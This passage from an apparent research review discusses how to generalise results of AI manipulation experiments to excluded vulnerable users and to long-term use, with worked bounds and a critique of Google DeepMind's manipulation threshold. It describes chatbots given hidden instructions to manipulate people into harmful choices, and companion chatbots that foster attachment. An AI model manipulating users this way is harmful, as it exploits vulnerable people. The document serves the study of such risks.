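The study provides the 5.2 but contains no information about *x*, however many people it recruits under the same rules.

### Narrowing the target or dropping the variable

Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transportability without positivity*, review two common responses to missing overlap. Researchers can narrow the target population to people like those in the study or drop the variable that causes the problem. Zivich and colleagues propose filling the gap with a simulation based on outside evidence.

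In the loneliness example, narrowing the target means reporting an effect of 6.5 points for only the 80% of users who aren't severely lonely. This is legitimate, but it doesn't help the company decide whether to leave the chatbot available to the other 20%. Readers may also forget the restriction and treat 6.5 points as the effect for all users.

Dropping the loneliness variable means applying the study's 5.6-point average to all users. This answers the original question, but it assumes that loneliness doesn't change the effect, which is hard to defend when the study found an effect of 5 points in one group and 8 in another. An analyst could make a similar mistake by recording people only as "lonely" or "not lonely". Severely lonely users would then be counted as moderately lonely, and the calculation would give 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8 points with no sign of a problem.

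Zivich and colleagues tested both responses on data from a trial that texted people an offer of either home testing kits for sexually transmitted infections or ordinary walk-in tests. They removed the women from the data, then tried to estimate the effect of offering kits at a simulated clinic where 57% of patients were women. Among the men, 53% of those offered kits took a test within six weeks, compared with 21% of those offered walk-in tests. Both responses gave figures that were too high when treated as estimates for the whole clinic, because the kits worked better for men than for women.

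The team could detect this error only because it had data on the women it had removed. Researchers who never enrolled severely lonely people have no such data to check their estimate against.

### Following a trend past the cut-off

Researchers can also extrapolate, or extend a trend to people outside the range of the study. The effect rises by 3 points from low to moderate loneliness. If it rises by another 3 points from moderate to severe, the chatbot shifts severely lonely people by 11 points, and the target effect is 5.2 + 0.2 × 11 = 7.4.

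| Approach | Effect assumed for severely lonely people | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the target | None | 6.5 points, for 80% of users |
| Drop loneliness | 5.6 points | 5.6 points |
| Count severe loneliness as moderate | 8 points | 6.8 points |
| Extend the trend | 11 points | 7.4 points |

The trend could break at a threshold. A moderately lonely person may still have one friend who will tell them the chatbot's advice is bad, while a severely lonely person may have nobody to ask. If losing that check raised the effect to 20 points, the true target effect would be 9.2, higher than any estimate in the table. Severely lonely people might instead be too withdrawn to act on anything the chatbot suggests. If that lowered the effect to 2 points, the target effect would be 5.6, and dropping the variable would give the right answer by luck. The study's data are compatible with all of these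 possibilities. They cover only two levels of loneliness, so they can't show whether the trend is a straight line even within the study.

*Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) measured how badly extrapolation can fail. It simulated HIV trials that admitted only people whose count of a certain immune cell was 300 or lower, although the target population included people with higher counts. Within the trials, the treatment worked better in people with higher counts. When this trend continued past 300, extrapolation was off by about 1% on average. When the effect stopped rising at 300, extrapolation was 22% too high, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true value in only 7% of the simulated trials. The interval missed so often because it allowed for uncertainty about the trend's slope but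 not about whether the trend continued past 300.

In the same paper, the researchers extrapolated from a real trial that included 276 women to a broader group of 1,932 women with HIV. They estimated that taking two drugs instead of one would raise the cell count by 51, but the interval ran from −47 to 150, so the second drug might have helped a lot or done harm. In this case, the wide interval made the uncertainty clear. When they narrowed the target to the 71% of women whose counts fell within the trial's range, the estimate was 78, with an interval from 41 to 115.

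In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment similarly rose with warmth up to a moderate setting and then fell, although this pattern concerns the chatbot and not the type of person. If the team had stopped testing at that setting, extrapolation would probably have predicted even stronger attachment to a warmer AI.

Extrapolation is safer over short distances and when researchers have good reason to expect the trend to continue. Eligibility rules often make it less safe. Researchers set a cut-off where they think the risk becomes unacceptable, so the people beyond it may be those most likely to respond differently.

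### Predicting the long term

A similar problem arises when researchers have, say, a four-week trial but want to know the effect after a year. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict that effect from short-term outcomes, called surrogates.

The surrogate index method needs two sets of data. The first comes from an experiment that records short-term outcomes. The second records both short-term and long-term outcomes, and the people in it don't need to have taken part in an experiment. Researchers use the second set to build a formula, the surrogate index, that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term ones. They then apply the formula to everyone in the experiment and compare the average predictions for the treatment and control groups.

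For example, suppose that after four weeks, a warm chatbot raises reliance by 8 points and daily use by 6 minutes compared with a colder one. In the second data set, each extra point of reliance at four weeks predicts 0.5 points more reliance after a year, and each extra minute of use predicts 0.2 points more. The predicted effect on reliance after a year is 8 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.2 = 5.2 points.

The method depends on three assumptions:

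- **Unconfoundedness.** The treatment and control groups in the experiment must be comparable, which random assignment ensures.
- **Surrogacy.** Once researchers know someone's short-term outcomes and starting characteristics, knowing which chatbot that person used must not improve the prediction.
- **Comparability.** The same short-term outcomes must predict the same long-term outcome in both data sets.

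Comparability plays the same role in extending an estimate over time as the assumption that people of the same type respond alike plays in extending it to other people. It also requires overlap, meaning that the second data set must include people similar to each participant in the experiment.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, that had raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They set aside Riverside's long-term results, built the index from three other places in California, and tried to recover the 6.4-point average from Riverside's early results.

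| Quarters of early results used | Average effect up to that point | Prediction from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded. With six quarters of results, assuming that the early effect would last gave an estimate almost twice the true figure, and the index largely corrected this error. But the index was further from the truth than the simple average when only one quarter of results was available. A short follow-up may therefore contain too little information for even a good method to correct the estimate.

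Athey and colleagues also checked the assumptions. With one quarter's results, surrogacy clearly failed, because the programme affected later employment in ways that the early results didn't capture. With six quarters' results, they found no sign that it failed. Comparability failed a statistical test even then, but the discrepancy was small enough that the prediction stayed close to the truth. These checks required the nine-year results from Riverside, which researchers who needed the method wouldn't have.

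### Fading appeal and growing attachment

The choice of surrogates matters most when short-term and long-term outcomes move in different directions. Athey and colleagues give the example of predicting purchases from clicks on adverts. If past adverts were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product. A clickbait advert gets clicks without creating any interest, so the past relationship between clicks and purchases would greatly overstate its effect on sales.

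How engaging people find a chatbot could mislead researchers in the opposite direction. People who enjoy a product more now will presumably use it more later in most cases. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm AI lost much of its extra appeal over four weeks, while people became sadder at parting from it. Suppose that in the second data set, each extra point of engagement predicts half a point more reliance after a year. The warm AI was 4 points more engaging than the cold one at the end of the trial, so the index would predict 2 points more reliance. If the gap in appeal had closed, the index would predict no difference, even if people had become strongly attached to the warm AI. If the warm AI had become less engaging than the cold one, the index would predict less reliance on it, even though actual reliance might be higher.

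An index that gets the direction wrong in this way is an example of the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) traces one form of the paradox to hidden causes that affect both the short-term and the long-term outcome. For example, a divorce might make someone talk to a chatbot more this month and rely on it more next year. In the second data set, early use would then look like a stronger cause of later reliance than it is. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for such hidden causes.

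Researchers can reduce these problems by including distress at parting, reliance and self-disclosure among the surrogates, because surrogacy is more plausible when the short-term measures capture more of the ways a chatbot can affect someone. But comparability may still fail. If users of older chatbots mostly left when they stopped enjoying them, the second data set will contain few people who enjoyed a chatbot less, grew more attached to it and stayed.

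The survey of Character.AI users could be a rough second data set, because it recorded their companionship use and self-disclosure twice, a year apart. But most of them didn't answer the second time, and the survey's questions would have to match the trial's.

Even perfect measurements at four weeks would miss what the chatbot does in week five. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) points out that a permanent change to a product keeps affecting people after the experiment, which violates the classical surrogacy assumption. The later effects of job training may largely follow from its early ones because the training ends, whereas a companion chatbot remains available every night and may collect more information about the user each time.

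### What online companies have learned

Sigerson and colleagues brought together 26 experts, including people from 15 online platforms, who routinely need to predict long-term effects. The experts generally agreed that an effect seldom changes direction between the short and the long run. In an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the results after two weeks and after two months would have led to the same decision about launching a feature 95% of the time. The experts also found that few predictors of a long-term effect were better than the short-term effect on the same outcome. This suggests that researchers who want to predict reliance after a year could reasonably measure reliance after a month.

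But getting a launch decision right is easier than estimating the size of an effect. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a paper on Netflix's experiments, lists novelty, user fatigue and clickbait among the reasons short-term and long-term effects can differ substantially.

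Some of the exceptions, where the short-term and long-term effects go in opposite directions, also look close to manipulation. Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. After one month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

Sigerson and colleagues mention that similar problems may arise with chatbots, but an index from another product is unlikely to solve them. The experts generally found that an index works only for experiments of the same kind, so one that predicts the effects of notifications may fail for changes to a news feed. To check an index for companion chatbots, researchers would need at least a few long experiments with them. Hackenburg and colleagues' ten-month follow-up could help validate predictions about the effects of a single conversation on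 policy, but not about the effects of months of daily use.

Short experiments also tend to over-represent a platform's most active users and miss anyone who doesn't log in during the test. An experiment on a companion app could therefore include many people who are already attached to it and nobody who quit the month before because it was making them miserable. Researchers would then have to correct for the missing people and the short duration together, and a surrogate index built only from users who stayed can't show what happened to the people who quit.

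## What can be claimed when correction fails?

If a study includes nobody from some group, reweighting cannot recover the effect on that group. But researchers can still calculate the smallest and largest possible average effect on all users, because the missing people are only a fraction of users and nobody's chance of making a harmful choice can change by more than 100 percentage points.

### Limits on the average

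Suppose 30% of eligible people make a harmful choice after talking to a neutral chatbot, and 50% do so after talking to a manipulative one. Manipulation raises harmful choices by 20 percentage points in this group. The study excluded 10% of the chatbot's users. If *x* is the effect on them, the average effect on all users is

0.9 × 20 + 0.1*x* = 18 + 0.1*x*.

The value of *x* could range from −100, if all the excluded people would choose harmfully with the neutral chatbot and none with the manipulative one, to 100, if the reverse were true. The average must therefore lie between 8 and 28 points. Assumptions about the excluded people narrow this range.

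| Assumption about the excluded people | Effect on them | Average effect on all users |
|---|---|---|
| None | −100 to 100 | 8 to 28 |
| Manipulation doesn't reduce their harmful choices overall | 0 to 100 | 18 to 28 |
| They are at least as susceptible as eligible people | 20 to 100 | 20 to 28 |
| They are at least as susceptible, and 40% would choose harmfully anyway | 20 to 60 | 20 to 24 |

The upper limit is lower in the last row because manipulation can't cause a harmful choice that someone would have made anyway. If 40% of the excluded people would choose harmfully with the neutral chatbot, manipulation can cause harmful choices in at most the other 60%.

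Researchers could measure that 40% without manipulating anyone, by giving excluded people the same choice after a conversation with the neutral chatbot. An ethics board would presumably approve this much more readily than a manipulation study. This measurement would narrow the range from 8–28 to 14–24, even without any assumption about susceptibility.

A monotonicity assumption specifies the direction of a relationship but not its size. One example is the assumption that excluded people are at least as susceptible to manipulation as the people studied. A weaker one is that manipulation doesn't reduce excluded people's harmful choices. Even the weaker assumption can fail, depending on what manipulation is compared with. In the health experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the chatbot with only a covert goal strengthened people's beliefs less often than the flip cards did. The stronger assumption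 is plausible for many vulnerable people, but no experiment has tested it on the people these studies exclude.

The average effect has a fairly narrow range, 20 to 24 percentage points, but the effect on the excluded people could be anywhere from 20 to 60 points. With a million users, manipulation would cause between 20,000 and 60,000 additional harmful choices among the 100,000 excluded people. Recruiting more eligible participants wouldn't narrow the range for the excluded people.

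These limits also depend on the 20 points and the 10% being exact. With 1,000 participants talking to each chatbot, the 20 points would have a margin of error of about 4 either way, which widens the range for the average from 20–24 to roughly 16–28. Even without sampling error, the upper limit would rise from 24 to 26 if the study had excluded 15% of users instead of 10%. With 10% excluded, the upper limit for an average over conversations would be 30 if the excluded users each had three times as many conversations as other users and the effect on each user were the same in every conversation.

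### Missing time

Bounds are much less useful for long-term exposure, because a one-session study lacks data on everyone who uses the chatbot regularly. Suppose a fifth of the eligible users talk to it every day, and a company wants to know the average effect after a year of people's usual use. The study might be a reasonable guide to the occasional users, who make up 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of all users. For the other 28%, the effect is unknown, so the average is

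0.72 × 20 + 0.28*x* = 14.4 + 0.28*x*.

With no assumption about *x*, the overall effect lies between −13.6 and 42.4 points, so the study doesn't establish that manipulation increases harmful choices overall. If 40% of the people in the missing group would choose harmfully anyway, the range is 3.2 to 31.2 points. Under the same assumption, the range for the daily users alone is −40 to 60 points.

A company could narrow the range by assuming that a year of use has at least as much effect as one session. But people may get used to a chatbot's arguments or forget them, so this assumption is harder to defend than the one about vulnerable people.

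### How different would other users have to be?

Everything so far assumes that eligible people outside the study respond like the participants. In a sensitivity analysis, researchers gradually relax such an assumption to see when the conclusion changes. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (Asiaee, Pal and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with a single number, Λ (capital lambda).

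Λ limits how much the outcomes of people in the target population can differ from those of similar participants who received the same treatment. If Λ = 1, the outcomes have the same distribution, which reweighting requires. If Λ = 2, each outcome can be between half and twice as common in the target population as among those participants.

In the example, let Λ = 1.2. With the manipulative chatbot, 50% of participants chose harmfully and 50% safely. Among other users, neither share can fall below 50/1.2 = 41.7%, so the share choosing harmfully lies between 41.7% and 58.3%. With the neutral chatbot, that share lies between 30/1.2 = 25% and 30 × 1.2 = 36%. The smallest possible effect is therefore 41.7 − 36 = 5.7 points, and the largest is 58.3 − 25 = 33.3 points.

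| Λ | Harmful choices with neutral chatbot | Harmful choices with manipulative chatbot | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 20 |
| 1.1 | 27.3% to 33.0% | 45.5% to 54.5% | 12.5 to 27.3 |
| 1.2 | 25.0% to 36.0% | 41.7% to 58.3% | 5.7 to 33.3 |
| 1.29 | 23.2% to 38.7% | 38.7% to 61.3% | 0 to 38 |
| 2 | 15% to 60% | 25% to 75% | −35 to 60 |

For outcomes on a scale, such as a rating from 0 to 100, the upper limit for each treatment comes from giving the participants with the highest ratings as much weight as Λ allows and those with the lowest as little. Asiaee and colleagues proved that these bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or assumptions.

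They also recommend reporting the tipping point, the smallest Λ at which the effect could be zero, which is about 1.29 here. Researchers can judge whether a difference that large is plausible by comparing groups of participants they did measure. Suppose that, with the manipulative chatbot, 54% of the lonelier half and 45% of the less lonely half made harmful choices. That corresponds to a Λ of about 1.2, which is below the tipping point, so an unmeasured difference of that size would not overturn the conclusion that manipulation increases harmful choices. This comparison is only a rough guide, because two halves of a healthy sample may differ far less than healthy people and people in crisis do.

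The method may also be too pessimistic. It allows for other users making harmful choices more often than participants when using the neutral chatbot, but less often when using the manipulative one. A trait such as impulsiveness would more plausibly shift both rates in the same direction, which would leave the effect closer to 20 points.

A larger sample doesn't make it safer to ignore such differences. In one of Asiaee and colleagues' simulations, the participants differed from the target population in a way the researchers hadn't measured. The ordinary 95% interval contained the true effect about 50% of the time with 200 participants, but less than 10% with 5,000, because the larger sample narrowed the interval without moving it closer to the truth. The same could happen if someone applied an estimate from 10,101 crowd workers to all chatbot users.

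Bounds that limit Λ can be useful even when bounds without that limit aren't. In another simulation, the interval for Λ = 2 always contained the true effect and was less than a fifth as wide as the interval based only on the assumption that outcomes stay within a fixed range.

This method starts from similar participants, so researchers can't use it to estimate the effect on children from a study of adults. They could treat an exclusion as another unmeasured difference and choose a Λ large enough to cover it, but this ignores what they know about the size of the excluded group. In the example, the most extreme case is that manipulation raises harmful choices among the excluded people from 40% to 100%. A Λ of 1.11 covers this case, but gives a range of about 12 to 28 points for the average effect. Using the size of the excluded group directly gave 14 to 24.

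### Filling the gap with an outside model

Zivich and colleagues would fill the gap with a simulation model, which here means equations based on outside evidence, not a language model playing a person. In their example of home testing kits, they used the men's data to build a formula for a patient's chance of getting tested. They then added one term for how women's testing differs from men's when the clinic offers walk-in tests, and another for how much more or less the kits help women than men. They couldn't estimate either term from data on men, so they drew 10,000 pairs of values from a range they considered plausible and recalculated the effect for each pair.

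The answer depended on that range:

- With both terms fixed at zero, the model overestimated the effect by about as much as ignoring the women did.
- With a wide range centred on zero, the estimate was less precise, but the kits still looked beneficial.
- With accurate values taken from the full trial, the estimate nearly matched the true answer.
- With the signs of those values reversed, the model overestimated the effect again.

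The men's data could not have shown which of these ranges was right. But Zivich and colleagues point out that analysts still make assumptions when they leave the missing group out of the calculation. If they apply the result to everyone, they in effect set both terms to exactly zero, which is a stronger assumption than a range of values around zero.

The opposite extreme is to report only bounds on the effect. Zivich and colleagues note that these limits come from a model that predicts either that all the women get tested or that none do. Women make up 57% of patients and the effect among men is 32 points, so the average effect across all patients could be anywhere from about −43 to 71 points. An outside model narrows that range, but the result then depends on the outside evidence.

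For manipulation, the evidence might come from a panel of psychiatrists who have seen trials with mildly and moderately depressed adults. Suppose they judge that the effect on the excluded 10% is most likely 35 points and certainly between 20 and 60. In a triangular distribution with that peak and those limits, 90% of values fall between about 25 and 53, which gives a range of 20.5 to 23.3 for the average over all users. This is narrower than the 20 to 24 from the bounds only because it relies on the panel's opinion, so researchers should report both ranges.

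Simulated users could also supply values for such a model, but nobody can currently check those values for people in crisis.

### Is the measured effect a lower bound?

Researchers who exclude vulnerable people can call their estimate a lower bound for the whole population only if the chatbot moves the excluded people at least as much, on average, as the people studied. Suppose it moves healthy adults by 20 points and the excluded people, who make up 10% of the population, by an average of *x* points. The population average is then 18 + 0.1*x*, which is at least 20 only if *x* is at least 20.

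A ceiling effect can make *x* smaller. If 85% of the excluded people would choose harmfully even with the neutral chatbot, manipulation can add at most 15 points, and the average effect can't exceed 19.5 points. The excluded people would still be the worst off, because at least 85% would choose harmfully after talking to a manipulative chatbot, compared with 50% of the eligible people.

Ceilings also make "equally susceptible" ambiguous. Akbulut and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios. Going from 30% to 50% harmful choices multiplies the odds by 2.33. In a group that starts at 85%, the same odds ratio would raise the share to only 93%, an increase of 8 points instead of 20. Evidence that two groups have the same odds ratio therefore doesn't establish that they have the same effect in percentage points.

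The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show signs of a ceiling effect. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people with fairly low initial agreement (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those with fairly high agreement (the 75th). The researchers suggest that people who already agreed may have had less room to change.

Habituation is another problem for the lower-bound claim. The first conversation with a chatbot may have more effect than the fiftieth, just as a warm AI's extra appeal shrank over four weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Only 14% of the AI's effect on policy opinions remained after a median of ten months, so an effect measured straight after a conversation isn't a lower bound on the lasting effect.

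Paid participants may also be more attentive than ordinary users. Hackenburg and colleagues screened out people who weren't engaged, and they acknowledge that text conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Suppose eligible people shift by 15 points in ordinary use instead of 20. The average effect on all users is then 13.5 + 0.1*x*, which reaches 20 only if the excluded people shift by 65 points. If 40% of them would make the harmful choice even without manipulation, their average shift can't exceed 60 points, so the lower-bound claim fails however susceptible they are.

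The experimental chatbots also had instructions to push people in a particular direction, which ordinary chatbots usually don't have. The effects measured in these experiments therefore aren't a lower bound on how often normal use harms people.

To call an estimate a lower bound, researchers have to assume that the average effect on the missing people, and under the missing conditions, is at least as large as the measured one, on the same outcome and scale. They also have to assume that eligible people outside the study respond at least as strongly as the participants. Not every missing group needs to be more susceptible. If half the excluded people shift by 10 points and half by 40, their average is 25, which is enough if the measured effect is no more than 25. Researchers who call an estimate a lower bound should state these assumptions and give their reasons for them.

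A lower bound is a weaker claim but easier to defend. If manipulation doesn't reduce harmful choices among the excluded people, and other eligible people respond like the participants, the average effect of one session is at least 18 points. A lower bound on the largest effect in any group requires no assumption about the excluded people. Because the participants are one such group, the largest effect under the conditions tested is at least 20 points, apart from sampling error.

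### What a low result can't rule out

A positive result can show that a capability exists, even if the participants were unusual. If a model leads 10% more healthy adults to choose a harmful option, it can manipulate some people, whatever its effect on others. A low result is much harder to interpret, because the model may still be dangerous for people or in conditions the study didn't include.

Suppose the effect among eligible people is only 2 points. If 10% of users are excluded, and 40% of those excluded would choose harmfully even without the AI's influence, the average effect on all users lies between −2.2 and 7.8 points. The model passes if a company requires the average to stay below 10 points. If the company instead requires that no group shift by more than 20 points, the study can't show whether the model passes, because the excluded people could shift by up to 60.

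An average can hide a lot of harm in a small group. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If manipulation raised the rate of harmful choices by 60 percentage points in a group of that size, the average over all users would rise by only 0.09 percentage points. For a chatbot with 500 million users, that would still be 450,000 more harmful choices.

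### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules in September 2025. The April 2026 version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), calls the threshold exploratory. A model reaches it if its conversations can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in situations the company has identified as high-stakes, and if this could reasonably lead to severe additional harm.

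The definition doesn't mention vulnerable people or length of exposure, but it would allow tests of both. The company could treat conversations with people in crisis as high-stakes, and the phrase "over the course of interactions" could cover months of use. However, the threshold is for misuse, so it doesn't obviously cover a companion chatbot that unintentionally feeds a user's delusion.

Google DeepMind applied an earlier version of these rules in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific. 421 of them had one conversation with a chatbot that was told to persuade them and given manipulative tactics it could use, and the other 189 read flash cards. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the cards on most measures, but not significantly more so than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company concluded that the model had not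 reached the threshold, or even come near the "alert threshold" meant to give early warning. In the section on manipulation, it doesn't say what effect would have triggered an alert.

The study was too small to show much about vulnerable adults, even if some took part. If a tenth of the participants were depressed, about 42 depressed people would have talked to the chatbot and 19 would have read the cards. The margin of error on the effect for depressed people would be about 27 points either way.

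Under the framework, a model that reaches no threshold is considered an acceptable risk to deploy, because it shouldn't have the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. That inference is reasonable for harms that depend on the average user, such as shifting public opinion before an election. If the excluded people are 10% of users, they can't change the average much. The inference is much weaker for harms concentrated among teenagers or people in crisis.

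The Gemini report contains a rule that could deal with this problem. If the company can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it labels the model accordingly and takes precautions. It initially couldn't rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though further analysis ruled this out. The same rule could apply to manipulation if the company's threat models (its descriptions of how a model might cause severe harm) included vulnerable users, because the evidence in the report can't rule out a large effect on them. The framework also provides for monitoring after release, which might catch some harms that a one-session study misses.

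Google DeepMind acknowledges some of these limits. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) describes the company's research as producing a toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", but warns that behaviour in the lab doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. King says the company is exploring how to test ethically in situations where users may be more susceptible, such as discussions of deeply held personal beliefs.

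### Vulnerable people in EU law

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It sets no minimum length of exposure. It doesn't mention loneliness, although a lawyer could perhaps argue that loneliness is a social situation.

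Under this provision, whether a chatbot illegally exploits fifteen-year-olds depends on what it does to fifteen-year-olds, so a range of 20 to 24 points for the average effect on all users hardly helps. Fifteen-year-olds don't have to be easier to persuade than adults for the provision to apply, because a chatbot that persuades both groups equally often might still cause significant harm only to the younger one.

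Experiments are also poorly suited to showing significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues note that Article 5 and the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. For ethical reasons, their own experiments avoid causing real harm, so they measure milder outcomes, which may still add up to a large harm for society. Neither a positive result nor a low one from such an experiment therefore establishes whether a system complies with the law. Regulators would also need evidence from the affected group, such as incident reports, chat logs and trials that vulnerable people can safely join.

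### A model statement

A report of a manipulation study should give the measured effect separately from anything that depends on assumptions about missing people. For the example in this section, with 1,000 participants talking to each chatbot, it might read:

In one 20-minute conversation, a chatbot with hidden instructions to manipulate people raised the share of harmful choices from 30% with a neutral chatbot to 50%, a difference of 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16 to 24). The participants were 2,000 paid adult volunteers in the UK who reported no mental health condition. About 10% of the chatbot's users are under 18 or have a mental health condition, and in a separate study without manipulation, 40% of people in these groups made harmful choices. The effect of manipulation on them could therefore be anywhere from −40 to 60 points, and the average effect on all users from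 14 to 24. If these groups are at least as susceptible as the participants, which no experiment has tested, the ranges are 20 to 60 and 20 to 24. All these ranges leave out sampling error and assume that users outside these groups respond like the participants. The study did not measure the effect of repeated conversations, and its results do not show that the chatbot is safe for minors, people with mental health conditions or long-term users.
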